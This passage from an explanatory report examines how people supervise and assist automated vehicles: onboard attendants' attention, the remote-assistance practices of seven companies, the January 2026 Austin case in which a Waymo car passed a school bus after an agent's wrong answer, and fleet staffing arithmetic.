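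| TaBuLa, in the small town of Lauenburg | Steering to let oncoming traffic pass, past parked vehicles and into a transport hub | Game controller hung from the neck, one main screen | 23 | 12% |

The last two columns differ on which attendants were busiest. Attendants in suburban Hamburg intervened every two minutes on average but rarely drove, probably because many of their interventions were single confirmations. The HEAT attendants intervened much less often but drove for longer, and they rated the job as requiring more effort. In each lab, observers classed only 7% to 15% of events as time-critical. The Lauenburg figures come from only four rides. In Kelheim and Kronach, the service providers told researchers that their shuttles ran in manual mode about half the time. These figures may differ from the Hamburg-area percentages partly because the latter include time spent standing still.

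Ergonomics drew the attendants' strongest complaints, with 40 of 41 comments negative. The builders had not planned for an attendant and added the workspace later, expecting it to be temporary. Attendants stood because they had no proper seat and could not see all the traffic or reach the controls from a passenger seat. In suburban Hamburg, the touchscreen for approving a maneuver was next to the door, so the attendant had to turn toward it after checking the road. An attendant in Lauenburg often hit the emergency call button by accident with an elbow or shoulder. One attendant at HEAT wanted the manufacturer to explain what had caused the incidents staff reported, so that staff could avoid similar ones.

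Even so, the Lauenburg attendants found their system much easier to understand, rating its transparency 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.7 at HEAT and 2.3 in suburban Hamburg. They also had more than two years' experience on average, while the others had well under one. With three people at each site, Schrank and colleagues cannot separate the effect of good design from that of long practice. All three trials ended in late 2021. The same types of shuttle were still common in German research projects when the study came out in 2024, but later vehicles may have better workspaces.

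### Why passive supervision is hard

Passive supervision means watching a system work and stepping in only when it fails, unlike the job of an attendant who stays busy confirming something every two minutes. As the ADS improves, the operator has less to do but must remain just as ready, and people are bad at staying alert when little happens. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour.

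Supervising an ADS is hard partly because the operator has to guess what it is about to do, whereas drivers know when they intend to brake. The operator may not realize that the ADS has missed a pedestrian until the vehicle fails to slow down, which leaves little time to intervene. Over many uneventful trips, operators also learn that skipping a glance usually has no consequences.

Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, tested how alert attendants were in Linköping, Sweden, where three shuttles ran on a 3.7 km route through a university campus and a nearby suburb. All eight attendants at the site took part in both halves of the research, though a new colleague had replaced one of them by the second. In May 2021, the researchers fitted each attendant with electrodes and eye-tracking glasses for about an hour at the start of an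 afternoon shift and again at the end. The attendants also rated their sleepiness every five minutes on a nine-point scale. For two months between August and October 2023, they wore activity trackers and rated their sleepiness and stress before and after each shift.

For the eye-tracking, the researchers chose six places on the route and decided in advance where an attendant needed to look at each one. Attendants failed to look left in 21% of the cases where they should have, right in 38% and backward in 58%. They spent about 3% of their time looking at their phones, and around 10% at one bus stop, although they used phones for some work tasks. They also watched a display of what the shuttle had detected, which helped them anticipate hard braking but could not show anything the sensors had missed.

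Tiredness probably does not explain most of the missed glances. Sleepiness rose by about one point over 50 minutes of supervision, and the attendants' blinks grew longer. But no attendant rated their sleepiness above 7, which means sleepy but not struggling to stay awake, and the attendants did not report being significantly sleepier at the end of the shift than at the start. They also divided their glances almost identically in both sessions. Ahlström and colleagues suspect that the attendants relied heavily on the shuttle, could not sustain their attention, or both. The shuttles had already been running for more than a year, so the attendants had had plenty of time to get used to them.

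An eye tracker records where people look but not what they notice, and some attendants may have monitored the sides with peripheral vision. Still, the researchers had heard that shuttles ran red lights and hit obstacles outside the recorded sessions, and they conclude that attendants sometimes did not intervene when they should have.

In the two-month study, 27% of shifts followed less than six hours of sleep, but the attendants rated their sleepiness at 7 or more only about 1% of the time and never reported being stressed. They may have coped well with short nights or underrated their sleepiness, or the trackers may have measured sleep inaccurately. Ratings before and after a shift could also miss drowsiness in between. A mathematical model estimated fatigue during the shift from sleep, time of day and hours worked. Its estimates peaked above the same threshold in about 4% of shifts. Ahlström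 and colleagues say that the mismatch between sleep and sleepiness needs more research.

Eight people at one site cannot show how common any of this is. Managers had picked them from a pool of bus drivers for their health and dedication, and they could take short breaks when needed, so the researchers call the results a best case. With eight people each making three laps, there were at most 24 passes of any one place per session, so the figures for individual places are uncertain. The general pattern of missed glances is more convincing, but it comes from early shuttles with their cameras switched off.

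Operators in the interview studies described themselves as more attentive than this. Twenty-four of the 26 Chinese safety drivers said supervising took more attention than driving, and few had noticed their attention slipping. The Oxfordshire operators said they were never bored and had no trouble concentrating. Both groups had reasons to stay alert. The Chinese drivers usually worked for no more than an hour at a time, on busy streets. In Oxfordshire, the operators swapped places every hour or two, and on the first route several had to correct the minibus two to four times in 12 minutes. Flower and colleagues suggest that the minibus's faults may have helped the operators perform better than they would have with a perfect vehicle.

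But neither study measured attention, and the people interviewed had jobs to protect or, in Oxfordshire, a trial they badly wanted to continue. Their accounts also suggest growing reliance on the automation. In the first weeks, the Oxfordshire operators took control "for every small reason." Months later, one of them watched the minibus mount the curb at a roundabout and did not take over immediately, because it usually corrected itself. This may have been good judgment from someone who knew the vehicle well, or an early form of the inattention that investigators found in the safety driver after the fatal Tempe crash of 2018. Interviews are not enough to establish which it was.

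Most of the Oxfordshire operators thought they could supervise for more than two hours at a time, and Flower and colleagues conclude that longer shifts may be possible in similar conditions. The Swedish results are a reason for caution, because sleepiness there rose within an hour even in attendants who felt alert.

### When the operator leaves the vehicle

New robotaxi services still often begin with a safety driver or supervisor on board. Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first in September 2026 with a safety driver behind the wheel and authorization for 15 supervised cars, according to Vanguard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* (2026). The Croatian company Verne also had a supervisor in its cars in Zagreb at the time.

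Eastern Eye's *Uber's robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride* reports that on one journalist's ride in London, the rear doors of a parked van seemed to swing open and the car braked sharply. The safety driver took over for a few seconds. Wayve said afterwards that it was confident the ADS would have handled the situation, but the takeover prevented anyone from seeing what the ADS would have done. Wayve could replay the scene in a simulator, but outsiders cannot check its claim for themselves.

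Other companies are removing the operator. Nuro has begun tests without a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026), and plans to carry employees before opening to the public in early 2027. On December 2, 2026, Uber and Motional announced driverless rides in Las Vegas, where Motional's cars had carried Uber customers with a person behind the wheel since March. One of the Chinese safety drivers foresaw this threat to the job in 2022 and wanted the technology to improve enough to make the work easier but not enough to eliminate it.

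Remote assistance agents, passenger support staff and field crews take over some of the operator's work. In Las Vegas, passengers can now reach Motional's staff through the Uber app or a screen in the car, as The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports. These staff can explain a sudden stop as well as an attendant could, but the passenger has to contact them first, whereas an attendant in Kelheim could see that someone was frightened and make a joke.

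It is unclear who would give hand signals to other road users without an operator on board, since a remote agent cannot wave a hesitant motorist past. Displays on the outside of the vehicle might replace these signals, but Schuß and colleagues point out that German rules on vehicle lighting are an obstacle to many designs.

Without an operator on board, the company also loses a source of information about its ADS. When the Oxfordshire operator took over before the old power station, the minibus had not yet done anything wrong or signalled for help. The takeover marked a place where the ADS drove badly enough to bother a professional driver. Without such takeovers, the company has to find these places from records of hard braking or wait for passengers and other road users to complain.

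## Remote assistance: from the vehicle's request to the human answer

When nobody on board can take over, help usually starts with a message from the ADS. An agent in an office, perhaps in another state or country, looks at the scene on a screen and replies. Of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey, Waymo gave the most detailed account of how it intends this exchange to work, in a letter dated February 17, 2026. That account can be compared with one well-documented failure five weeks earlier in Austin, Texas, when a Waymo agent gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it.

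### How Waymo handles a request

A vehicle requests assistance when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. Waymo's ADS also sends requests when it could continue alone, so a request does not mean that the car is stuck. Sending requests early makes sense if they take little effort to handle, since a late answer wastes little more than the agent's attention. Requests range from a simple cabin check to a suggested path around an obstacle.

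The mix of requests changes as the software improves. Motional wrote that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026, after it had improved lane changes and other ways of getting around obstacles. This change suggests that an agent's experience becomes outdated quickly, because most of what Motional's agents handle now was a small part of the job four years earlier. Without the totals, these shares cannot show how often Motional's cars needed help.

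While the car waits for an answer, the ADS still performs the dynamic driving task. It keeps tracking other road users and brakes if necessary, because Waymo does not use agents to avoid collisions. It also keeps processing the situation that prompted the request. If a van that looked parked pulls away, for example, the car no longer needs advice. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The requests that agents answer are therefore mostly those the ADS could not resolve within a few seconds, and they are probably harder than average.

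At Waymo, software matches each request with an available agent whom the company has certified for that type of request, so agents do not choose their vehicles. Tesla's agents do not choose either; they can connect only when the company's software assigns them a case. The agent has usually not been following the car, so they know what led up to the request, such as a police officer's gesture half a minute earlier, only if the screen shows it.

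Waymo's letter gives little detail about what is on that screen. Zoox gives more detail about its tool, which shows what the vehicle's sensors and microphones pick up and the ADS's next planned action. Motional's agents can use the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin. Some of Waymo's agents can presumably see inside, since they check whether cars are occupied.

The agent's reply may be a single fact or a suggested path. Waymo designed the ADS to refuse an unsafe path and says that it tests this with every software release. In a 2024 video that the company cites as an example, an agent suggests a route, but the car waits because the ADS has detected a cyclist about to enter that route. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so. Waymo chose the clip, but it fairly illustrates a check that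 can work, because the ADS detected the cyclist itself and did not need the agent to be right.

The interaction typically lasts only seconds. When the car moves on, the agent returns to the pool and takes a request from another vehicle. Leaving so quickly keeps agents available, but they may never learn how their advice turned out.

Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, handles collisions. In January 2026, a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph braked but hit a child who had crossed quickly between two cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), in the trucking magazine Land Line, reports investigators' preliminary finding that an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

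Waymo wrote that it designed the ADS to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent confirms the collision. In Santa Monica, the car hit someone and stopped in its lane, which may well have been the right place to stop. It then moved to the curb because an agent directed it to, although the ADS presumably did the steering.

### What the seven companies allow

The seven companies differ in what an agent's advice can include. The table's last column gives one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. Several of those figures come from follow-up correspondence that Senator Markey's office reported, and the rest of the table comes from the companies' letters.

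| Company | What agents can send | Remote movement | Where agents work | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure | None | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approval of the vehicle's proposed choice, or another suggestion | None | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Approval of a plan, another path, or a direction to move or stop | None | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
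| Nuro | "Limited, structured input" | None | US, sites not named | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advice, a changed path or destination, system reboots | Short nudges forward or back; remote driving as a last resort | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Waymo | Answers to questions, suggested paths | A 2 mph tool, used only in training as of February 2026 | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
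| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, a suggested path | None | Several US centers | Worst case 333 ms |

The latency figures come from the companies themselves and do not all measure the same thing. Waymo gives medians, while May Mobility gives a usual range. A "worst case" of half a second must exclude lost connections, because there is no limit on how long those can delay a message.

Some of the permitted advice gives agents more influence over the vehicle than the word "advice" suggests. May Mobility's agents can approve a choice that takes the vehicle outside the driving behavior the company approved beforehand, although the ADS still has to validate the choice and can reject, adjust or delay it. Motional's agents may direct a vehicle to move or stop near an emergency scene. Nuro's phrase could cover almost anything, and the company said that giving more detail in public could create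 security vulnerabilities or disclose confidential information.

The companies also disagree about which older job this work resembles. Aurora compares its agents to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Senator Markey compared Waymo's agents to aircraft dispatchers, but Waymo's head of operations, who flew Navy fighters for a decade, rejected the comparison because aircraft dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. That distinction is fair, but it counts partly against Waymo. A dispatcher who has followed a flight for an hour knows why it is late and what the crew has tried, while an agent from the pool has to work out the vehicle's situation from the screen.

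### Latency and thinking time

Latency covers only the transmission. The software also has to assign the request to an agent, who then has to look at the scene, understand it and enter a reply. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that average is five seconds, then at Waymo's median latencies the signals going out and back would take 0.3 seconds (6%) for an agent in the United States and 0.5 seconds (10%) for one in the Philippines. Most of the rest is probably the agent's thinking time.

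Senator Markey's office treats the longer overseas latency as a safety risk because dangers on the road can arise in tenths of a second. Waymo replies that the network route matters much more than physical distance, noting that its centers in Arizona and Michigan have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. The office responds that Waymo's own figure for overseas latency is two-thirds higher than its domestic one. Both sets of facts can be true if distance matters across an ocean but makes little difference between the two US centers.

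The more serious weakness in the office's argument is that a danger that arises in tenths of a second will be over before any agent replies, wherever the agent sits, so the ADS has to handle it alone. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous.

The time between the camera image the agent judged and the car's response to the answer seems a better measure. An answer that the road is closed will usually still be true a minute later, but an answer that the light is green may be false after five seconds. Most of that delay comes from the agent's thinking, not the network. The ADS can correct for an outdated answer if it detects the light changing, but it may have sent the request because it could not read the light. None of the seven letters gives the time from image to response.

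Sometimes a vehicle's request gets no answer. Aurora wrote that its trucks would then make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Other companies' vehicles stop or pull over when the connection fails. Senator Markey's office reads these arrangements as an admission that the vehicles rely on their agents. The vehicles do rely on agents to finish some trips, since a car stopped at the side of the road hasn't delivered its passenger, but that doesn't mean they need an agent to stop safely. However, the office also doubts that a vehicle can always get off the road without help, and one of Waymo's own precautions partly supports this doubt.

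### Moving a vehicle from a distance

As a precaution, Waymo has a tool for moving a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road but is still partly in the traffic lane. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team could prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it has left the lane. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training, but it presumably built the tool because it thought the ADS might someday leave a car in that position.

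Waymo does not regard this as remote driving. The fixed speed and angles leave the agent little to control, but a person would still decide whether and when the car should move. Tesla has a similar command called "nudge," a short move forward or back at low speed, which it lists among its ordinary commands, separately from remote driving.

Tesla's agents drive a vehicle remotely only after they have tried everything else. The ADS must grant access, and the vehicle must be moving at 2 mph or less when the agent takes control. The ADS then limits the speed to 10 mph. The software also limits acceleration, and it checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before accepting commands. Elsewhere in its letter, Tesla gives a stricter rule, that direct control may begin only when the vehicle is stationary, and does not explain the difference.

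Latency matters much more here, because the agent is reacting to a picture of where the car was. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 10 mph is 1.3 meters ahead of the picture, and at 35 mph it is 4.7 meters ahead. The car travels farther while the agent reacts and the command is sent back. A low speed limit is therefore a sensible precaution, but Tesla gave no latency figure.

Tesla allows remote driving so that an agent can promptly move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for a first responder or a field crew. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get in and drive it away, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A remote driver might have been quicker, if one had connected in time and could see where to go.

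Aurora, by contrast, designed its trucks to accept no remote steering, braking or acceleration. It presents this as a security benefit, since an intruder cannot use those controls either. Tesla has to protect its remote-control channel, and says it does so with encryption and hardware-based authentication of its agents.

#### What experienced remote drivers report

In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues at the University of Oxford questioned professional remote drivers, whereas most studies of remote driving put beginners in simulators. They contacted 35 people and received 16 completed questionnaires from staff of five companies. They then interviewed four remote drivers for about half an hour each. Most worked in Germany or the United States, and nearly all drove passenger vehicles.

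Eleven of the 16 found remote driving more stressful than driving from inside the vehicle, and none found it less stressful. One interviewee compared driving 100 kilometers remotely at 25 km/h in a dense city to driving 1,000 kilometers at 250 km/h. Others also described heavy fatigue, and most never drove for more than two hours at a time. They missed the feel of acceleration and found speed and depth hard to judge, as LOXO's staff did in Switzerland. When the connection failed, a driver could feel "completely disempowered" even though the vehicle had its own emergency system.

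Drivers said that certain camera views required less head movement than looking around from the driver's seat. The UK Law Commission had warned that remote drivers might feel detached from the consequences of their actions, but the interviewees denied this and said they were more alert than in a car. They may have wanted to defend their occupation, and some people were reluctant to take part in a study that could make it look bad.

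Getting used to the work took anywhere from one or two drives to several months, and one driver thought the brain needed up to six months to adjust fully. The interviewees also considered daily driving essential for keeping the skill, even for experts. This is a problem for Tesla, whose agents drive remotely only as a last resort and so get little practice on real roads. They will get even less as the ADS improves. Tesla's agents do train behind the wheel and on simulated cases, which should help, though some drivers in the Oxford study thought adapting took weeks of regular work.

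Taking over partway through a trip is also hard. One interviewee could not imagine changing drivers during a drive, because the new driver needs time to get oriented. A Tesla agent always takes over partway through, usually after the ADS and the milder commands have failed to resolve the situation. However, the agent moves a nearly stationary vehicle a short distance, while the Oxford drivers kept up with city traffic. Hardin and colleagues chose full-time remote drivers because the workload was high, and they caution that agents who only assist may face different difficulties, so the study does not establish how hard remote assistance is.

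### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus displaying these signals to stop. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

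In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used video to help reconstruct what followed. An empty Waymo car coming the other way, in the left eastbound through lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No," and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and nobody crashed.

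The car responded correctly at first and committed a violation only after the agent's answer. But it might have moved even without an agent. Waymo's vehicles had passed several stopped school buses in Austin the previous fall, for a reason the company explained in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces those earlier cases to an August 20, 2025 software release that changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed the ADS to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, the ADS sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17.

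The filing does not mention remote assistance. On January 12, two months after the update, the car stopped again, then passed the bus after receiving a human's answer. According to the filing, the main fix was to stop the ADS from prioritizing keeping out of the way. That would not help when an agent tells the car that the bus has no active signals.

### Why the ADS did not reject the answer

Companies present the ADS's own check as the main safeguard against bad advice. Senator Markey's office argues that what happened in Austin casts doubt on this assurance. I agree, but the companies promised different things. Waymo wrote that it designed the ADS to refuse unsafe path suggestions and, more loosely, that the ADS can reject suggestions when appropriate. Zoox made the strongest promise, writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk."

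The ADS can check a suggested path relatively easily because it has its own sensors. The sensors and the agent can fail separately, so the sensors may detect a cyclist the agent has missed.

A factual answer is harder for the ADS to reject when it requested the answer because its own reading was uncertain. In Austin, the ADS would have needed good evidence that the signals were active to reject the "No", and with such evidence it would have had less need to send the prompt. It could still have remained cautious, but only if its designers had specified how much weight to give an agent's answer that conflicted with the sensor data.

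An example with invented numbers shows the effect of that trust. Suppose that the ADS estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and that its designers assume agents answer this question correctly 99% of the time. In 1,000 such scenes, 900 would have active signals, and agents would wrongly answer "No" in 9 of them. They would correctly answer "No" in 99 of the other 100. A "No" therefore lowers the estimated chance of active signals from 90% to about 8% (9 of 108 cases). Waymo has not published how its ADS combines an agent's answer with its own estimate, and it may use a simpler rule, but any system that gives agents' answers this much weight will usually follow them when they are wrong.

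Whether 8% is low enough to justify driving on depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Waiting at a school bus that turns out to have its signals off delays some traffic, but passing one that is loading children could kill a child. The threshold for driving on should therefore be far below the threshold for a maneuver such as changing lanes around a parked truck.

The obstacle check would not have helped either, because the way past the bus may well have been clear. Drivers have to stop for a school bus even when they see nobody in the road, since a child may step out from behind it. Waymo points out in its recall filing that cars passing buses could still detect and avoid pedestrians. This lowers the risk but protects pedestrians less than stopping does, especially a child whom the bus hides from the sensors until the last moment.

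The prompt may have made a mistake more likely because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. The ADS could not tell whether a "No" meant that it was some other vehicle or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Separate questions would have made some errors easier to catch. For example, if the agent had confirmed that it was a school bus but denied that its signals were active, the car could have waited for a second agent to agree. Requiring a second agent would take more staff time, but only for answers that would let a stopped car proceed.

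The Austin case shows that the ADS will not always prevent an agent's wrong answer from leading to a bad maneuver. The risk is probably greatest for factual questions that the ADS still cannot answer on its own by the time the agent replies. A single wrong answer does not show how often agents err, or whether Waymo's cars would do better without them. Agents may prevent many mistakes that investigators never see.

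### Possible causes, and the investigations since

The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why the agent answered "No." Passing vehicles might have briefly blocked the view. The agent might have misread the question, pressed the wrong button or hurried, since Waymo measures handling time as well as correctness. The picture might also have been poor, as Hardin and colleagues' remote drivers said that a weak connection can leave video so compressed that the surroundings are hard to make out. If the agent had only a still image, it might have been taken between flashes of the lights, though the stop arms should have been visible.

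Senator Markey's office asks whether high latency gave the agent outdated information. Ordinary latency is an unlikely explanation. By the time the agent answered, the Waymo car had stopped and four other vehicles had passed the bus, so the scene had probably looked much the same for several seconds, and a delay of 150 milliseconds would not have hidden it. A frozen picture could have, but that would be a connection fault, which need not be related to the agent's distance from the car.

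The office also asks whether the agent had a US driver's license. It criticizes Waymo at length for using agents in the Philippines, who need only a local license, but its account of the Austin case omits that the agent was in Michigan. The wrong answer therefore came from the domestic staff whom the office considers safer. This shows that moving every agent to the United States would not remove the problem, although a single case cannot establish that overseas agents are just as reliable. The agent had to say what was visible on the screen, and a driving test does little to measure how well someone reads video of an unfamiliar street.

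Waymo has defended its overall record but does not appear to have commented publicly on the agent's answer. When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, chief safety officer Mauricio Peña said Waymo was confident it performed better around school buses than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In February, two weeks before the NTSB published the agent's answer, Waymo declined to give Senator Markey details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, calling them confidential business information.

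CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027. The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the software fix worked, because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the company said it had finished the update. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. However, that period includes the summer school vacation, and the lack of citations doesn't show whether the software improved or agents gave better answers. NHTSA intends to determine what caused the later incidents, which could show how many of them followed a reply from a person, as the one on East Oltorf Street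 did.

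## Fleet managers, staffing and overload

The agent who answered the question on East Oltorf Street dealt with one car. A fleet manager looks after the whole fleet and keeps track of which cars need charging, which streets are closed and where help is running short. The job matters most when many vehicles need help at once. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power outage caused so many requests that Waymo's agents fell behind, and cars waited at dark traffic lights.

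### A fleet manager's shift

Published accounts of the fleet manager's job mostly describe how it should work. Wolf and colleagues collected tasks from 21 earlier publications and divided them between a fleet manager and a remote assistance agent. In their framework, the fleet manager decides where vehicles go, and the agent makes the decisions that affect safety on the road.

During quiet periods, the fleet manager mostly checks traffic news, delays and battery levels. If a street closes, the manager can adjust the vehicles' map so they don't drive up to the closure and request help there. The table shows how the framework divides the work when something goes wrong.

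| Situation | Fleet manager | Remote assistance agent |
|---|---|---|
| A street closes | Reroutes the vehicles heading for it | Helps any vehicle already stuck there |
| A vehicle reports that it cannot continue | Judges how urgent the request is and passes it on | Looks at the scene and approves or suggests a maneuver |
| A vehicle behaves oddly but reports nothing | Asks an agent to look at it | Connects, watches, and can order a stop |
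| Someone calls about an emergency | Contacts the emergency services and turns on the hazard lights | Helps to move the vehicle if responders need it out of the way |
| The agent cannot solve the problem | Sends a field crew and arranges a replacement vehicle | Switches off the ADS and tells the fleet manager |

When a vehicle behaves oddly without reporting it, the framework relies on the fleet manager to notice, for example from an unexpected reading. Wolf and colleagues leave open whether the fleet manager should also be able to stop a vehicle directly. Giving the command takes only a moment, but someone watching a whole fleet may not know whether it would leave the vehicle on a tram track.

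Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, had proposed a similar division after a literature review and a workshop with developers. If incidents are frequent, they would let the fleet manager, whom they call a dispatcher, approve simple maneuvers to avoid a handover. They also expect that agents could work for several companies' fleets on demand, while each dispatcher stays with one fleet. The handover would then have to include everything the agent needs to know about an unfamiliar service, and Schwindt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied how to do this.

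Both proposals have the fleet manager pass requests to agents. That is practical for a dozen shuttles, but nobody can rank a hundred requests a minute. Waymo's software assigns requests to agents directly. In a large fleet, a fleet manager is probably more useful dealing with whatever is causing the requests.

### How long one answer takes

The number of agents a fleet needs depends partly on how long an agent spends on each request. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2023) timed this at a prototype workstation in Germany. The 34 participants, aged 23 to 31, had the engineering qualifications that German law requires for the job. They spent 5 to 10 minutes getting to know the workstation, and then an experimenter took them through each task.

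Seven screens showed the vehicle's camera views, its technical condition, the waiting requests and a map. In one task, the simulated vehicle had misinterpreted reflections in a puddle, and the participant had to give it permission to drive on. In another, the participant set waypoints to take the vehicle around a parked one through the oncoming lane. In the third, the participant chose a new route around a closed road.

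Participants did each task on its own and then again during two versions of a memory test. A recorded voice read a digit every five seconds, and participants said whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that. The test represented other demands on an agent, such as a second vehicle or a passenger who wants to talk.

On average, participants took 6 to 8 seconds to accept a request, with or without the memory test. They then took another 29 to 34 seconds to complete the puddle task and 45 to 54 seconds to complete the others. They took about 7 seconds longer with the harder memory test than with the easier one, but not significantly longer than with no test. Practice may explain this, because everyone did the tasks without the test first.

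Participants did notice the extra load, rating their workload at about 6.5 without the memory test and 10.3 with the harder version, on a scale from 1 to 21. Their ratings of how well they understood the situation fell from about 7.6 to 6.0, on a scale from −5 to 13. Schrank and colleagues therefore recommend giving passenger calls to someone other than the agent. The advice seems sound, although listening for digits is only a rough substitute for calming a passenger.

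The timings are only a rough guide to a real service. Participants repeated the same three routine tasks, one vehicle at a time, so an unfamiliar problem would probably take longer, while a trained agent answering a yes-or-no question may need only a few seconds. The researchers measured speed but not whether agents would answer correctly in ambiguous scenes, so a quick "No" like the one in Austin would have looked like good performance.

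### How many vehicles one person can watch

Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) examines the monitoring part of the fleet manager's job. At Coventry University in England, 24 participants watched three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles in separate trials. They had to spot any vehicle that needed help and hand it to another operator. The study separated monitoring from helping because earlier studies had combined them and produced estimates ranging from two to 12 vehicles per person.

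In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each trial lasted 15 minutes, and each vehicle appeared as a video on a shared 50-inch screen. Beside the video, a timer showed how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason. The border turned amber after the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds, and red if the vehicle could not determine whether it would be able to move again. Scenes designed to prompt a call for help came about once every ten minutes per vehicle, so a participant with nine vehicles faced nearly one a minute.

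Participants understood the situation best with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help when the vehicle did not need it. The study's abstract reports that people could handle temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says performance with nine "dropped considerably." Both could be true, since a visible drop among 24 people may not be statistically significant, but the abstract was peer reviewed and the press release presumably was not.

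The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to call for help, whether or not it was needed. Passenger pickups and drop-offs, which averaged 45 seconds, accounted for 54% of the unnecessary calls. Participants could not see whether anyone was getting in or out, and one said they suspected a malfunction more the longer they waited. A view of the cabin or a message about the passengers might have prevented many of these calls.

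In the last scene for one vehicle in each trial, the researchers kept the border from turning amber. They expected participants to miss more problems, but participants called for help more often. Bogg and Birrell think the amber border reassured people that the vehicle had detected its delay. If so, it also discouraged some calls in scenes where help may have been needed.

The vehicle's text message had the strongest effect. When the message requested help, participants provided it 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time. They were mostly following the vehicle's assessment. That works if the vehicle detects when it is in trouble, but a fleet manager is most useful when the vehicle fails to detect this, and the experiment provides less evidence about those cases.

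A real shift lasts hours rather than 15 minutes, and problems are probably much rarer. The participants were experienced drivers with little practice in monitoring, and they took 13 seconds on average to respond. Over a long shift they might get faster, or they might stop looking carefully, as the shuttle attendants in Linköping seem to have done. The finding of five to seven vehicles is best read as applying to short, busy periods.

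The figure of five to seven vehicles per person is not a limit for remote assistance. At that ratio, watching a fleet of 3,000 would take roughly 430 to 600 people at a time. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty for that many vehicles in February 2026, or about 43 vehicles per agent. It needs fewer people because its agents answer requests instead of watching the vehicles. The higher ratio is not evidence of overload, because the workload depends on how many vehicles request help at the same time. A telephone help line can have thousands of customers per employee for the same reason.

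### The staffing arithmetic

A team's offered load is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes, which gives the number of agents the requests would keep busy. If 100 requests arrive each minute and each takes half a minute, the load is 50 agents. When the load is greater than the number of agents on duty, requests arrive faster than the team can answer them, and the queue keeps growing.

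If Waymo's 70 agents spend 30 seconds on each request, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If each vehicle in a fleet of 3,000 needs help once every half hour, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute, which the team can manage. If each vehicle needs help every ten minutes, the fleet sends 300 requests a minute and the queue grows by 160 a minute.

After ten minutes at that rate, 1,600 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes more than 11 minutes to reach an agent. If requests then fall back to 100 a minute, the team can reduce the backlog by only 40 requests a minute, so it needs another 40 minutes to catch up.

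The request rates and the 30-second handling time are assumptions, since Waymo's post gives neither. The result depends heavily on the handling time, as the table shows for the same 70 agents.

| Time per request | Requests the team can answer per minute | At 100 requests a minute | At 300 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
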